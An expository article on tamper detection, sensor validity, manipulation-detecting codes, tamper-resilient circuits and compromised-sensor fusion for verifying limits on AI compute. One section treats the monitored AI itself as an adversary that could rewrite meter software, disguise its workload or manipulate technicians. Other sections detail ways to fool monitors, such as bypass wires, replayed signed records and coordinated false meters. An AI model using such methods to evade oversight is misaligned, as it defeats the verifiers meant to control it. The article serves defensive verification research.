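# Tamper detection and provably valid sensors for monitoring AI hardware and deployments

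## What tamper detection and sensor validity mean

Tamper detection is the sensing of physical interference with a device as it happens. Makers of bank machines and cryptographic processors have worked on it for decades, mostly to protect secret keys from anyone who gets hold of the hardware. It matters for artificial intelligence because any rule about computing power is hard to verify. Developers train and run the largest AI models on accelerators, specialised chips that fill data centres. A foreign government that wants to know what those chips are doing has to rely on instruments in the developer's building, which are of little use if the developer can secretly alter them.

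In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) asked for formal models that can be used to prove a device will detect tampering, and for sensors with provably valid readings. Both face the same problem, which is that a proof applies to a model, and the physical device may not match that model, especially when someone else controls it.

Suppose a developer has promised another country to leave part of a data centre idle. One server tray in that part holds four accelerators. Inspectors have enclosed the tray in a metal case, along with a power meter, a thermometer, some sensors that monitor the case, and a small processor with a secret key for signing messages. The developer is the prover, the party that holds the hardware and makes a claim about it. The verifier, the party the claim must convince, is an agency abroad. It sees what arrives over the network and what its inspectors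 find on occasional visits.

This week, the developer claims that nobody has opened the tray and that its accelerators have done no serious work. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for chips that can provide evidence of how they are used. Four of them at full load would draw nearly 5 kilowatts. The developer claims that the tray never drew more than 1 kilowatt.

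### From the tray to the verifier

The claim passes through four links between the tray and the agency: the tray's physical state, the sensor reading, the signed record and the verifier's conclusion. Any one of them can fail while the other three are sound.

An attacker can change the hardware's physical state by drilling through the case and touching a probe to a circuit, or by swapping a chip, and can do so before inspectors close the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) cites the Snowden documents, according to which the US National Security Agency intercepted hardware in transit and planted backdoors in it. If the sensors record a reference state on the day of sealing and look for departures from it, an implant that was already there counts as normal.

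A sensor reading can be wrong even when the sensor works perfectly. If a wire carries four fifths of the current around the power meter, the meter correctly measures the current that passes through it, but that is only a fifth of what the chips use. Sensors that monitor the case have similar blind spots. Staat's group monitored a server by sending radio waves through the closed case and checking for changes in the signal. In a complicated interior, the waves cover some places poorly, so the designer has to add antennas or accept the gaps.

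The next link is the signed record. In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its own hardware and software that others can check remotely. A valid signature shows that a holder of the key signed those particular bytes. It is no evidence that the reading was true when it reached the processor or, if an attacker has copied the key, that the processor was involved in signing.

Two technologies protect the key and the software that uses it. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. It lets a chip sign a record of the software loaded on it. Petrie and Aarne report that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a measurement of random manufacturing variation. The device derives a key from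 this measurement when it needs one, so there is no stored copy for a scanner to find. If the measurement came from a conductive mesh in the wall of the case, cutting the mesh would spoil the key. However, the key must exist briefly while the device uses it, and an attacker with a probe on the right wire could read it then.

The agency now has an authentic power reading, but it still has to infer what is happening from it. Low power in this tray doesn't rule out heavy work in another tray that the developer never declared. Missing readings are also hard to interpret, since networks fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate whenever it fails to arrive.

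Alarms are ambiguous too, because detectors err in both directions. The false alarm rate is how often a detector fires without tampering, and the miss rate is how often it fails to fire when there is tampering. Designers trade one rate against the other when they set the alarm threshold. Staat and colleagues note that repeated measurements of an untouched case always differ slightly, and that fans and temperature changes add to the difference, so the threshold has to be above this normal variation. An attack that disturbs the measurements less than the fans do will not trigger the alarm.

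In a hypothetical deployment, 10,000 trays each check themselves once a minute, with one false alarm per million checks. That is 14.4 million checks and about 14 false alarms a day. If the sensors miss half of all break-ins, an operator who opens one tray escapes notice half the time, but one who opens twenty escapes with a probability of 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. Mediocre detection can therefore be good enough against large-scale cheating. However, this calculation assumes that the misses are independent. They are not independent if the operator has found a trick that defeats this model of case, because the same trick works on all twenty trays.

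### What a protected device can do about tampering

The usual vocabulary has four terms. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey Weingart wrote at IBM in 2000, explains most of them by comparison with older kinds of security.

Tamper resistance makes interference slow, difficult or expensive, as the steel of a bank vault does. But an attacker who gets through and puts everything back may never be noticed. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace that a later inspection can find. Weingart's example is a white paint that bleeds red when scratched. The paint doesn't prevent the scratching, so tamper evidence always needs an inspection schedule that people keep to. The two work well together because if a case takes days to get through and inspectors check its paint every day, they may catch an attack in progress.

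Tamper detection means that the device senses interference while it happens. This requires sensors, which need power. Staat and colleagues conclude that the monitoring must run from a battery and that even a brief loss of power has to count as a loss of integrity, since nobody can know what happened while the monitoring was off.

Tamper response is whatever the device does after it detects tampering, from sending an alarm to disabling itself permanently. A common response is zeroisation, the erasure of secret keys. If the sealed tray erases its key, it can no longer sign messages, so the "all OK" messages stop and the agency abroad learns that something is wrong, even if the attacker has blocked every other alarm. The tray must erase the key before the attacker obtains it, because otherwise he can keep signing messages himself.

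In the United States and Canada, accredited laboratories test cryptographic hardware against a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a chip maker's summary, level 1 requires little beyond production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that detects tampering at its removable covers and doors and immediately erases unprotected secrets. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure and adds protection against faults that an attacker induces. The standard itself, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), describes the levels as qualitative, so a rating does not measure how often tampering goes undetected. It also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

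### Who might tamper with the tray

How much of this the tray needs depends on who the attacker is and what he is afraid of.

A covert operator is a developer that wants to cheat and still be believed. Tamper evidence is enough against this adversary. Cheating benefits the developer only while the agency does not know about it, so a developer that expects inspectors to find a broken seal in three months has a reason not to break it. The seal does not have to prevent tampering or even report it promptly. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat a tamper-evident enclosure as sufficient for verifying past use, where the aim is that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. This argument holds only if inspectors actually get in, the penalty outweighs the gain, and three months of forbidden computing is not enough to give the developer a decisive advantage. The last condition seems the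 least likely to hold for AI, and a seal cannot ensure that it does.

An overt operator does not mind being caught. It openly leaves the agreement and opens the tray, so the agency learns nothing new from the broken seal. Little is lost if the agreement was only meant to keep an honest record of the past, but any promise to limit what the chips do in future is now worthless, because the chips still work. Erasing the signing key does not help, since an accelerator can multiply matrices without it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the controls. They are not very confident that an enclosure with this response would hold. They think that a nation-state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that outsiders cannot say what this would cost per device.

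An outside thief wants the keys or the model in the accelerators' memory, and the developer and the agency both want to stop him. He may not care if they discover the theft afterwards, so evidence of tampering comes too late. The tray can respond by erasing its keys and data, which is milder than destruction. It also has to report the break-in. Otherwise somebody may put a compromised tray back into service, and its records would be accepted as genuine.

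The last adversary is the AI system that the instruments monitor. Unlike the other three, it is already inside the case. A mesh that detects drilling does not stop a program running on the chips inside the mesh. Such a program might rewrite the power meter's software, arrange its work so that the readings look innocent, or persuade a technician to help. Tegmark and Omohundro consider adversaries of this kind throughout, and they expect capable AI systems to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery and blackmail. On sensors, they say only that someone might hack a single video camera and alter its stream. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate, auditable processor for checking an accelerator's work, which should help somewhat here, provided that the AI cannot write to it.

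### The two problems of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro hold that only mathematical proof can make highly capable AI safe. Their paper ends with a list of research problems, and Sections 9.9 and 9.10 cover tampering and sensors. Their whole scheme depends on hardware that checks a proof before it permits an action, such as an accelerator that runs only programs that have a certificate of safety, so anyone who can alter that hardware can disable the scheme.

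Section 9.9 calls for provable formal models of tamper detection. The device would carry sensors for conditions such as temperature, electric and magnetic fields, electromagnetic radiation, acceleration and pressure. It would also have a precise contract, meaning a formal rule that the hardware enforces, stating when and how to warn the rest of the network and when to delete sensitive information. For the sealed tray, the contract might require the device to send a warning when the temperature drifts and erase the key when the mesh breaks. Fuses could also disable the hardware, and a laboratory could destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material if someone broke in.

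The section sets two very different standards for the guarantee. It first calls for a design that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack", and later for proofs of detection of "every physically possible attack". Engineers can meet the first standard by listing attacks and proving that the design is safe against them. The second includes attacks that nobody has thought of, so a list is not enough. A proof might instead argue from physics that anything entering the case must disturb some field by at least a certain amount, and that the sensors always register a disturbance of that size. The paper does not supply such an argument, but calls for others to develop the approach and make it formal.

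Tegmark and Omohundro admit two limits. An attacker who spends enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so the wider network has to survive the loss of single devices. Self-destruction also allows denial of service, because an attacker who cannot get into the tray can still trigger its defences and destroy the hardware. If the contract treats a power cut as tampering, the attacker may only need to pull a plug and wait for the battery to run down. Accidents can trigger the defences too. The false alarm rate that a verifier can accept therefore depends on the response. With the invented figure of 14 false alarms a day from earlier, sending an inspector to look at a tray each time would be a nuisance, but burning out four accelerators each time would be a disaster. Tegmark and Omohundro still expect destructive elements to make physical attacks less rewarding on the whole. That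 seems right for thieves and for operators who want working chips, but it is wrong for saboteurs, who want the hardware destroyed.

Hardware security depends on sensors to detect adversaries, unexpected situations and modifications, so people need high confidence in the sensors. Section 9.10 calls for a formal framework for quantifying and increasing the reliability of sensor information. One way to check sensors is to compare several that give overlapping information. If a power meter in the tray showed 900 watts while a thermometer beside it showed a temperature consistent with 5 kilowatts, that would be grounds for suspicion. The eventual aim is very high confidence in the state of a physical system, backed by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs.

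### A definition of a valid sensor

The section on sensors never defines "valid", and a proof needs a definition. A workable one is that a sensor is valid if its reading lies within a stated error of the true quantity, with stated confidence, against a stated adversary. In symbols:

$$\Pr\big[\,|R_a - Q_a| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

Here *A* is the set of actions available to the adversary, and *a* is any one of them. *Q* is the true quantity and *R* is the reading, and both may depend on *a*. The allowed error is ε, and δ is the chance that the reading is off by more than that. The probability comes only from noise in the instrument. The inequality has to hold for every *a* because the adversary can choose the worst one.

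Suppose ε is 50 watts for the power meter in the tray. A reading of 900 watts then supports the claim that the tray was drawing less than 1 kilowatt at that moment. The developer's claim covers a week, which at one reading a minute comes to 10,080 readings. If δ is one in a thousand, about ten of those readings could be wrong by more than 50 watts. Lowering δ to about one in ten million per reading is enough to keep the chance of even one such error during the week below one in a thousand.

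An ordinary calibration certificate covers the error and the confidence but not the adversary, because the people who calibrate instruments mostly worry about drift and wear. For the tray, *A* might contain everything that the developer can do from outside the case, such as heating it, shaking it or disturbing its power supply. *A* would then exclude fitting the wire around the meter if that requires opening the case. A meter can therefore meet the definition of valid and still be wrong by nearly 4 kilowatts at full load, if somebody fitted the wire before the inspectors closed the lid.

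A tamper detector fits the same definition. The true quantity is then whether anyone has interfered with the case, and δ bounds both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The miss rate is harder to estimate. An engineer can estimate the false alarm rate by leaving a tray alone for a year and counting the alarms, but the miss rate depends on *A*, and δ does not include the chance that an attacker does something outside that set.

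## Mathematical models of tampering with data and circuits

Cryptographers model tampering as an experiment. A device encodes a message *s* as a longer string *c*, the codeword. The adversary picks a function *f* from a family *F* of allowed changes and replaces *c* with *f*(*c*). The device then decodes *f*(*c*) and gets either a message or the error symbol ⊥, which means it has detected a change.

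$$c \leftarrow \mathrm{Enc}(s), \qquad \tilde c = f(c), \qquad \tilde s = \mathrm{Dec}(\tilde c)$$

*Non-Malleable Codes* (Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2010) uses this experiment to compare the guarantees of different codes. The tampering family *F* is the set of alterations against which a proof holds, so it corresponds to the set *A* in the definition of a valid sensor. The adversary knows how the encoder and decoder work, but not the random numbers the encoder draws.

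In the sealed tray, *s* might be a power reading stored in memory until the processor signs it, or it might be the signing key. The agency needs the reading to be true and the key to stay secret, and a code that ensures one may not help with the other. The experiment starts only when *s* reaches the encoder, so no code helps if somebody has bypassed the power meter.

### Codes that detect changes

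If any two codewords of an ordinary error-correcting code differ in at least *d* places, the decoder can detect up to *d* − 1 changed bits. That works well against noise, but an attacker may change more bits than that, which could escape detection.

Algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) codes allow any number of changed bits and restrict what the attacker can read. Cramer, Dodis and colleagues (2008), in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*, consider a store that the adversary cannot read, but to whose contents he can add any offset Δ. The code must satisfy the following for every *s* and every Δ, even if the adversary already knows *s*:

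$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(s)+\Delta)\notin\{s,\bot\}\big]\le\delta$$

The one-time pad, a real encryption scheme, behaves this way. It hides a message perfectly, but anyone who flips a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message.

Suppose the tray stores its power reading in hundreds of watts, as a number from 0 to 100, and does all its arithmetic modulo 101. Since 101 is prime, these numbers form a field, which means that addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work as usual. To store *s*, the tray draws *x* at random from the 101 elements and writes

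$$(s,\; x,\; x^3+sx)$$

The decoder recomputes the third number from the other two and returns ⊥ if it doesn't match.

Suppose the true reading is 4.8 kilowatts, so *s* = 48, and the tray randomly picks *x* = 10. Then *x*³ + *sx* is 1,480, which is 66 modulo 101, and the tray stores (48, 10, 66). The developer wants the reading to be 9. If he only subtracts 39 from the first number, the decoder computes 1,000 + 90, which is 80 modulo 101 and doesn't match the stored 66. He would also have to add 14 to the third number, but that correction depends on *x*, which he can't read.

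In general, he adds *a* to the first number, *b* to the second and *e* to the third, with *a* ≠ 0 because he wants to change the message. He escapes only if

$$(x+b)^3+(s+a)(x+b)=x^3+sx+e$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling *x*³ and *sx* leaves

$$3b\,x^2+(3b^2+a)\,x+(b^3+sb+ab-e)=0$$

He chose *a*, *b* and *e* without knowing *x*, so *x* is the only unknown in this equation. If *b* ≠ 0, the coefficient of *x*², 3*b*, is not zero modulo 101. If *b* = 0, the equation becomes *ax* = *e*, where *a* ≠ 0. The equation therefore has degree one or two, so it has at most two solutions. The change goes undetected for at most two of the 101 possible values of *x*, a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%.

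An attacker who knows *s* can reach that bound. The offsets −39, +1 and +51 change the 48 to a 9, and they pass the check only when *x* is 2 or 10.

Two per cent is too high for a real device, but a larger field lowers the bound. With 2<sup>64</sup> elements, the same proof gives 2/2<sup>64</sup>, or about one in nine quintillion. Adding an offset in that field flips a chosen pattern of bits, so the bound covers every possible pattern.

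For a message this short, the cube isn't needed. Cramer's group describe an earlier code that stores (*s*, *x*, *sx*) and misses only one change in 101. However, that code treats the whole message as a single field element, so a long message needs an enormous field and the check grows along with it. The newer construction cuts the message into *d* pieces and uses the check

$$x^{d+2}+s_1x+s_2x^2+\dots+s_dx^d$$

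The code's miss rate is at most (*d* + 1)/*q* in a suitable field of *q* elements. The code adds fewer than 300 bits to protect a one-megabyte message with a miss rate of 2<sup>−128</sup>, whereas earlier codes added nearly two megabytes.

Longer messages need the high power of *x*. If a message has two pieces and the check is only *s*₁*x* + *s*₂*x*², an attacker who knows the message can add *b* to *x*, subtract 2*s*₂*b* from *s*₁, and add a constant he can calculate to the check. In the field of 101 elements, this tampering passes every time. Similar mistakes have been published. Cramer and colleagues report that a rival scheme by Obana and Araki, published with a claimed proof of security, is completely insecure.

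The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the hardware meets four conditions. The attacker must be unable to read the store, the random numbers must be truly random, the decoder must be intact, and the attacker must be able to change the stored value only by adding a fixed offset. A fault that forces a bit to 0 violates the last condition, because its effect depends on the bit's previous value.

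In *Tamper Detection and Continuous Non-Malleable Codes*, Jafargholi and Wichs (2014) study which families of tampering functions a code can detect. A code detects a family *F* if its decoder returns the error symbol ⊥, with high probability, whenever the adversary applies any function *f* in *F* to a codeword. They prove that such codes exist if *F* is sufficiently smaller than the set of all functions and each *f* meets two conditions. First, *f* must leave few codewords unchanged, because the decoder cannot detect tampering that has no effect. Second, the output of *f* must vary widely when its input is random. All low-degree polynomials meet these conditions except constants and the identity function.

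### Why no code can detect overwriting

The condition on varied output is meant to prevent a very simple attack. A developer who can overwrite the tray's memory can write (9, 0, 0) without knowing *x*, and the check will pass because 0³ + 9 × 0 = 0.

A better code would not help. Take any code, choose a message *s*\* and let *c*\* be a valid encoding of it. Suppose *F* contains the function that replaces every codeword with *c*\*. Then for every other message *s*,

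$$\mathrm{Dec}(f(\mathrm{Enc}(s)))=\mathrm{Dec}(c^*)=s^*\neq\bot$$

The change escapes with probability 1, whatever random numbers the encoder drew, because the decoder receives a perfectly genuine codeword.

A secret key only partly solves this problem. If every record in memory carries a signature, the developer can't produce a new *c*\*, but he can save a signed record from an idle night and copy it over the record of a busy one. To catch this, the agency needs a time or sequence number in each record and a clock or counter to compare it with. This requires the extra physical assumption that the developer can't overwrite the clock or counter.

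### Non-malleable codes and split storage

Since detection is impossible here, Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs define a weaker property called non-malleability. A code is non-malleable if tampering either leaves the message unchanged or produces something unrelated to it. Formally, each *f* in *F* must have a probability distribution *D<sub>f</sub>* that doesn't depend on the message *s*. A draw from *D<sub>f</sub>* is a message, ⊥ or a marker meaning "same". For every *s*, the result of the tampering experiment must be statistically close to a draw from *D<sub>f</sub>*, with "same" replaced by *s*.

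Non-malleable encoding protects a stored secret from attackers who try to learn about it by altering it. Dziembowski's group cite a result by Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton that random faults during the computation of a single signature in RSA, a widely used signature scheme, can produce a faulty output that is enough to recover the private key. An attacker who changes one bit of a stored key and watches how the device behaves may learn something in a similar way. If the key is stored in a non-malleable encoding, the device uses either the original key or an unrelated one after the change, and its behaviour reveals nothing extra about the original key.

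A non-malleable code does much less for the power log. The definition allows 48 to be overwritten with 9, because 9 is unrelated to 48. *Non-Malleable Coding Against Bit-wise and Split-State Tampering* (Cheraghchi and Guruswami, 2013) points out that storing the message with no encoding is already non-malleable against overwriting. So I would not expect a non-malleable code to give an agency abroad unaltered readings. It might keep a signing key uncompromised, which is still worth having. If the developer overwrites the key with his own, his signatures will no longer match the public key the agency has on file.

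Even this weaker goal is impossible if *F* contains every function, because one of them decodes the codeword, flips the last bit of the message and encodes the result again, producing a message related to the original. But codes do exist for very large families. There are 2<sup>*n*2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> functions from *n*-bit strings to *n*-bit strings. *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes* (Cheraghchi and Guruswami, 2013) shows that for any family of at most 2<sup>2<sup>α*n*</sup></sup> of them, with α below 1, some code works and can devote nearly a fraction 1 − α of its bits to the message. The proof uses randomly chosen codes, however, which are generally far too large to write down or run.

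Engineers therefore need efficient codes for particular families of tampering. One such family is bit-wise tampering, where the attacker keeps, flips, sets to 0 or sets to 1 each bit independently of the others. Dziembowski and colleagues wrap an AMD code inside a second code in which any small group of bits reveals nothing about the message. If the attacker sets only a few bits, the effect is the same as adding an offset that is independent of the message, which the AMD code detects. If the attacker sets nearly all of them, the few remaining bits reveal nothing about the message, so the outcome doesn't depend on it. If the attacker sets an intermediate number, the result is almost certainly not a valid codeword.

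Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs wrote in 2010 that, as far as they knew, bit-wise tampering covered most of the attacks that people had demonstrated in practice. Chabanne, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Malleable Codes from the Wire-Tap Channel*, give the example of an attacker who uses a laser to inject faults into a smart card whose memory he cannot read. Their code is simpler and faster than the 2010 one, but its proof holds only if the attacker sets at least some minimum number of bits to 0 or 1. An attacker who only flips bits shifts the message by an offset that he can calculate, which breaks the guarantee. He succeeds with fewer kinds of fault than the theorem allows because he does not set the minimum number of bits that the proof requires.

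Models with split storage can allow much stronger tampering. The device keeps half of the codeword on each of two chips, and the attacker can change each half in any way that doesn't depend on the contents of the other. He can still overwrite both halves with a valid codeword, so detection remains impossible. But splitting the codeword makes non-malleability possible, because the attacker would need both halves at once to decode the message, edit it and re-encode it. Cheraghchi and Guruswami prove in *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes* that at most half of the stored bits can carry the message.

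Efficient codes took longer to develop. Aggarwal, Dodis and Lovett (2014), in *Non-malleable Codes from Additive Combinatorics*, built one for messages of any length, but Cheraghchi and Guruswami estimated that its codewords are about *k*<sup>7</sup> bits long for a *k*-bit message. Taken literally, that is about 550 gigabytes for a 64-bit key. Later constructions have far shorter codewords.

For the tray, the separation between the parts of the codeword matters more than the codeword's size. Two memory chips a few centimetres apart are both in the developer's building, and the theorem no longer applies if the developer can read one and use what he learns to alter the other. Putting the chips in different countries would fit the model better, but it would hardly be practical for a tray that needs its key every minute.

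### From stored data to whole devices

The attacks described so far target only data, but a device also has circuits that read the data. *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (Gennaro, Lysyanskaya et al., 2004) proposed a model that separates the two. The attacker can apply any efficiently computable function to the memory but can't read it, and can neither read nor alter the circuit. The memory holds the secret and a signature on it, and the circuit destroys the device if the signature is invalid.

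The self-destruction prevents a simple way of reading the key. The attacker sets the first bit of the memory to 0. If the device still works, the bit was already 0, and if the signature fails, it was 1. He could repeat this for every bit of the key, but because the device self-destructs after a wrong guess, he can usually learn only a few bits.

Dziembowski's group note that this limit fails if many devices share a key, because an attacker who ruins one device can continue on the next. Recovering a random 256-bit key this way would ruin about 128 devices on average. An operator with the 10,000 trays of the earlier example could easily spare that many, so each tray needs its own key.

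Their own compiler also separates a protected circuit from exposed memory, but stores the secret in a non-malleable code. The device decodes the secret before each use and encodes it afresh afterwards. Tampering leaks nothing extra, and the device can update its own state because it needs no outside signature. However, *F* cannot include all efficient functions.

An attacker with enough time will tamper more than once. Jafargholi and Wichs distinguish attacks that build on earlier damage from attacks that always start from the original codeword, which are possible if the attacker can restore a saved copy of the memory. If the damage persists and the device destroys itself at the first ⊥, codes exist for nearly the same range of families of tampering functions as with a single attempt. If the attacker can restore the original and the device never destroys itself, every tampering function *f*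 must again have few fixed points and varied output. Battery-backed memory that nobody can roll back therefore loosens the conditions on *f* and also makes the engineering easier.

An attacker who can also tamper with the circuit can defeat a component that checks for tampering and erases the key, by permanently forcing the component's output wire to read "correct". *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) presents a defence that avoids this weakness. In its model, the attacker chooses up to *t* wires anywhere in the circuit in each clock cycle, and sets each to 0, sets it to 1 or flips it. The faults can be permanent, so the attacker can damage every wire over time.

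The transformed circuit has no single checker that an attacker could disable. *Tamper Resilient Circuits*, by Kiayias and Tselekounis, explains that the circuit spreads each bit over many wires in a random encoding and keeps many copies of each wire, so a fault probably produces an invalid combination. The error then spreads from gate to gate until it erases the memory. The circuit's size grows roughly in proportion to *t*. The theorem guarantees only that the attacker learns nothing beyond what he could learn by using the device normally, and he can always stop the device from working.

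Ishai and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can insert wires, because such an attacker could run one from each memory cell to the output and read the key. They also exclude an attacker who reads every wire at once, and they assume a bound on the number of faults per cycle. An attacker who slows the clock could fit more faults into a cycle, so they suggest using memory that loses its contents unless the circuit refreshes it regularly.

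A later construction in *Securing Circuits against Constant-Rate Tampering* (Dachman-Soled and Kalai, 2012) tolerates faults in a constant fraction of the wires, however large the circuit, and lets the attacker learn at most logarithmically many secret bits. Kiayias and Tselekounis observe that it relies on tamper-proof gates, including one with an unlimited number of inputs. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea of AMD codes to computation, with an attacker who can add a fixed value to every wire.

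Kiayias and Tselekounis let the attacker change gates instead of wires, for instance by turning an AND gate into an XOR gate. They prove that this attacker is strictly more powerful than one who tampers with wires, even if the wire attacker can alter many more wires than the gate attacker alters gates. Gate tampering also breaks the 2006 construction when its random bits come from special gates, because the attacker can replace those gates and remove the randomness. The 2006 theorem still holds, because its *F* includes only tampering with wires. Using pseudorandom generators instead of the special gates makes the circuit secure again.

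In the same paper, however, Kiayias and Tselekounis show that no transformation can protect a useful cryptographic circuit if the attacker can alter as many components as there are gates on the longest path from input to output (the circuit's depth). Making the circuit wider or having it self-destruct doesn't remove this limit.

### Tamper-proof tokens and physical functions

Some protocols assume that the hardware is tamper-proof. In *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* (Katz, 2007), one party puts a program in a token and hands it to another, who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The maker may cheat by loading a different program, but the token can't communicate with the maker after it is handed over. From this, Katz builds protocols that stay secure when they run alongside any others, which is impossible in general without some trusted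 setup. If the agency built the tray's processor as such a token, the developer's tampering family would be empty, but the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

*A Formalization of the Security Features of Physical Functions* (Armknecht, Maes and colleagues, 2011) replaces a blanket assumption with properties that an engineer can try to estimate by measuring a given object. It treats a PUF as a physical object together with a procedure for measuring it, and defines three properties in terms of probabilities. Robustness means that the same object gives the same answer when measured again. Physical unclonability means that an adversary can't manufacture a second object that behaves like the first. Unpredictability means that an adversary can't work out new answers from earlier ones. None of these definitions requires the answer to change after tampering, which is the property the sealed tray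 needs most. A PUF could satisfy all three and still give exactly the same answer after somebody had drilled through the case.

Measurements of a PUF are noisy, so a device usually stores public helper data that lets it recover the same key each time. An attacker can alter that data. Cramer and colleagues show how to detect such changes in a closely related setting, where a device derives a key from noisy secrets such as fingerprints. In suitable designs, altering the helper data shifts the recovered key by an offset that the attacker can work out, and AMD codes are designed to detect such offsets. Part of the key can then authenticate the helper data, even though the attacker has shifted the key. Their proof assumes a public random string, built into all the devices, that the attacker can read but not change. It also assumes that the secret has enough randomness, which again depends on the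 physical object.

### Drills, lasers and replaced parts

Each theorem here holds for one family *F*, but the theorems can't be used to determine which *F* describes a physical attacker. A laser pulse that flips single memory bits is in the bit-wise family. The same laser aimed at a transistor can make it conduct. Kiayias and Tselekounis count this as changing a gate, so it falls outside the 2006 family of wire faults. Which effect a pulse has depends on the chip's layout and on how finely the attacker can focus the beam.

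Drilling fits the theory less well. The hole itself does no harm in any of these models, but a probe inserted through it can violate their assumptions. A probe that reads the memory breaks the privacy that AMD codes and non-malleable codes rely on, and a probe that connects two points adds a wire, which Ishai et al. rule out. An attacker who replaces the whole processor can run any decoder, or none, and the replacement could then be detected only if the attacker had failed to copy a key from the original.

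A designer can enlarge *F* to include more of these attacks, up to the limits set by the impossibility results, but doing so requires more storage or a larger circuit. The case, the mesh and the inspectors have to keep out the remaining attacks. Calculations with codewords can't give the probability that a drill will get through a mesh unnoticed, so testers have to estimate it by drilling into real enclosures.

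## What can be proved from sensors when some are compromised

An agency that doubts a power meter can install several and compare their readings. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this but left open how much it can guarantee. The codes in the previous section can't help because they protect a reading only once it is in memory. Theorems about groups of sensors, mostly from control engineering, do provide guarantees. Each assumes a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls or on what he can do to the equipment they measure, and its guarantee fails beyond that limit.

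### Voting with intervals

Suppose two trays share a supply cable and the agency has fitted five meters to it, each accurate to within 0.2 kilowatts. A reading of 10.0 then stands for the interval from 9.8 to 10.2. At some moment the five intervals, in kilowatts, are

$$[9.8, 10.2],\quad [9.9, 10.3],\quad [10.0, 10.4],\quad [6.8, 7.2],\quad [6.9, 7.3]$$

The five readings can't all be right. Their average is 8.88, which is outside every interval, and an attacker with a single compromised meter could move the average by any amount.

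Interval fusion, devised by the computer scientist Keith Marzullo, assumes that at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty or compromised. It finds every value that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the sensors' intervals and returns the smallest interval that contains all of those values. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) notes that the result is guaranteed to contain the true value if the assumption holds. In that case, at least *n* − *f* of the intervals are honest, and every honest interval contains the true value.

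With *n* = 5 and *f* = 2, the method finds the values that lie in at least three intervals. The three high intervals are the only three that all overlap, so the result is their overlap, [10.0, 10.2], and the two low meters don't affect it.

Now suppose the developer, who already controls the two low meters, takes over the one that showed [10.0, 10.4] and makes it report [7.0, 7.4]. Three intervals overlap from 7.0 to 7.2, and only two overlap near 10. The method returns [7.0, 7.2], which is about 3 kilowatts too low, and the two uncompromised meters look like the compromised ones. The agency can't detect the mistake from the readings, so it has to justify its choice of *f* another way, such as by inspecting the meters.

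If *f* is less than half of *n*, compromised meters can also distort the result only by a limited amount. Any value in at least *n* − *f* intervals must lie in at least *n* − 2*f* honest ones. With five meters and two compromised, that means at least one honest interval, which also contains the true value, so the two values can't differ by more than the interval's width of 0.4 kilowatts. An attacker can still distort the result within that limit. If both compromised meters reported [9.8, 10.2], the result would widen from [10.0, 10.2] to [9.8, 10.2], and the agency would have no reason to suspect them.

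A small change in the inputs can also cause a large change in the result of Marzullo's method. If the two false intervals were both [9.4, 9.8], they would just touch the honest interval that starts at 9.8, and the result would be [9.8, 10.2]. Lowering both by 0.01 kW would change the result to [10.0, 10.2]. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, which *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* also describes, takes the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end and the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end. It returns [9.8, 10.2] in both cases, so here it is more stable than Marzullo's method but less precise in the second case.

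The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, as *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes it, looks for the value that lies in the most intervals. It would find the same overlap here, but its guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the sensors are compromised, so at most one of the five meters can be compromised. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) presents a method that doesn't require the verifier to know how accurate each sensor is. With *N* sensors and *q* of them compromised, the method takes every group of *N* − *q* sensors and measures how far their readings are from the group's average. It needs *N* − 2*q* ≥ 1, so it tolerates up to two compromised meters out of five.

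If the agency only wants to know that something is wrong, it can raise an alarm whenever the five meters' intervals have no value in common. An attacker then has to compromise all five meters to hide an error of more than 0.4 kilowatts. However, a single meter that is broken or controlled by a saboteur can set off the alarm.

### Systems that change over time

Readings taken over time can contain more information than readings taken at one moment. Suppose the accelerators in a tray sit on a heavy metal block that loses almost no heat, and each kilowatt warms the block by 1 degree a minute. If a thermometer shows 30, 34 and 38 degrees at one-minute intervals, the accelerators are drawing 4 kilowatts. The agency can therefore use a thermometer to measure power, provided it knows how the block gains and loses heat.

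Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculate how many compromised sensors this kind of inference can tolerate. Their basic model is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t$$

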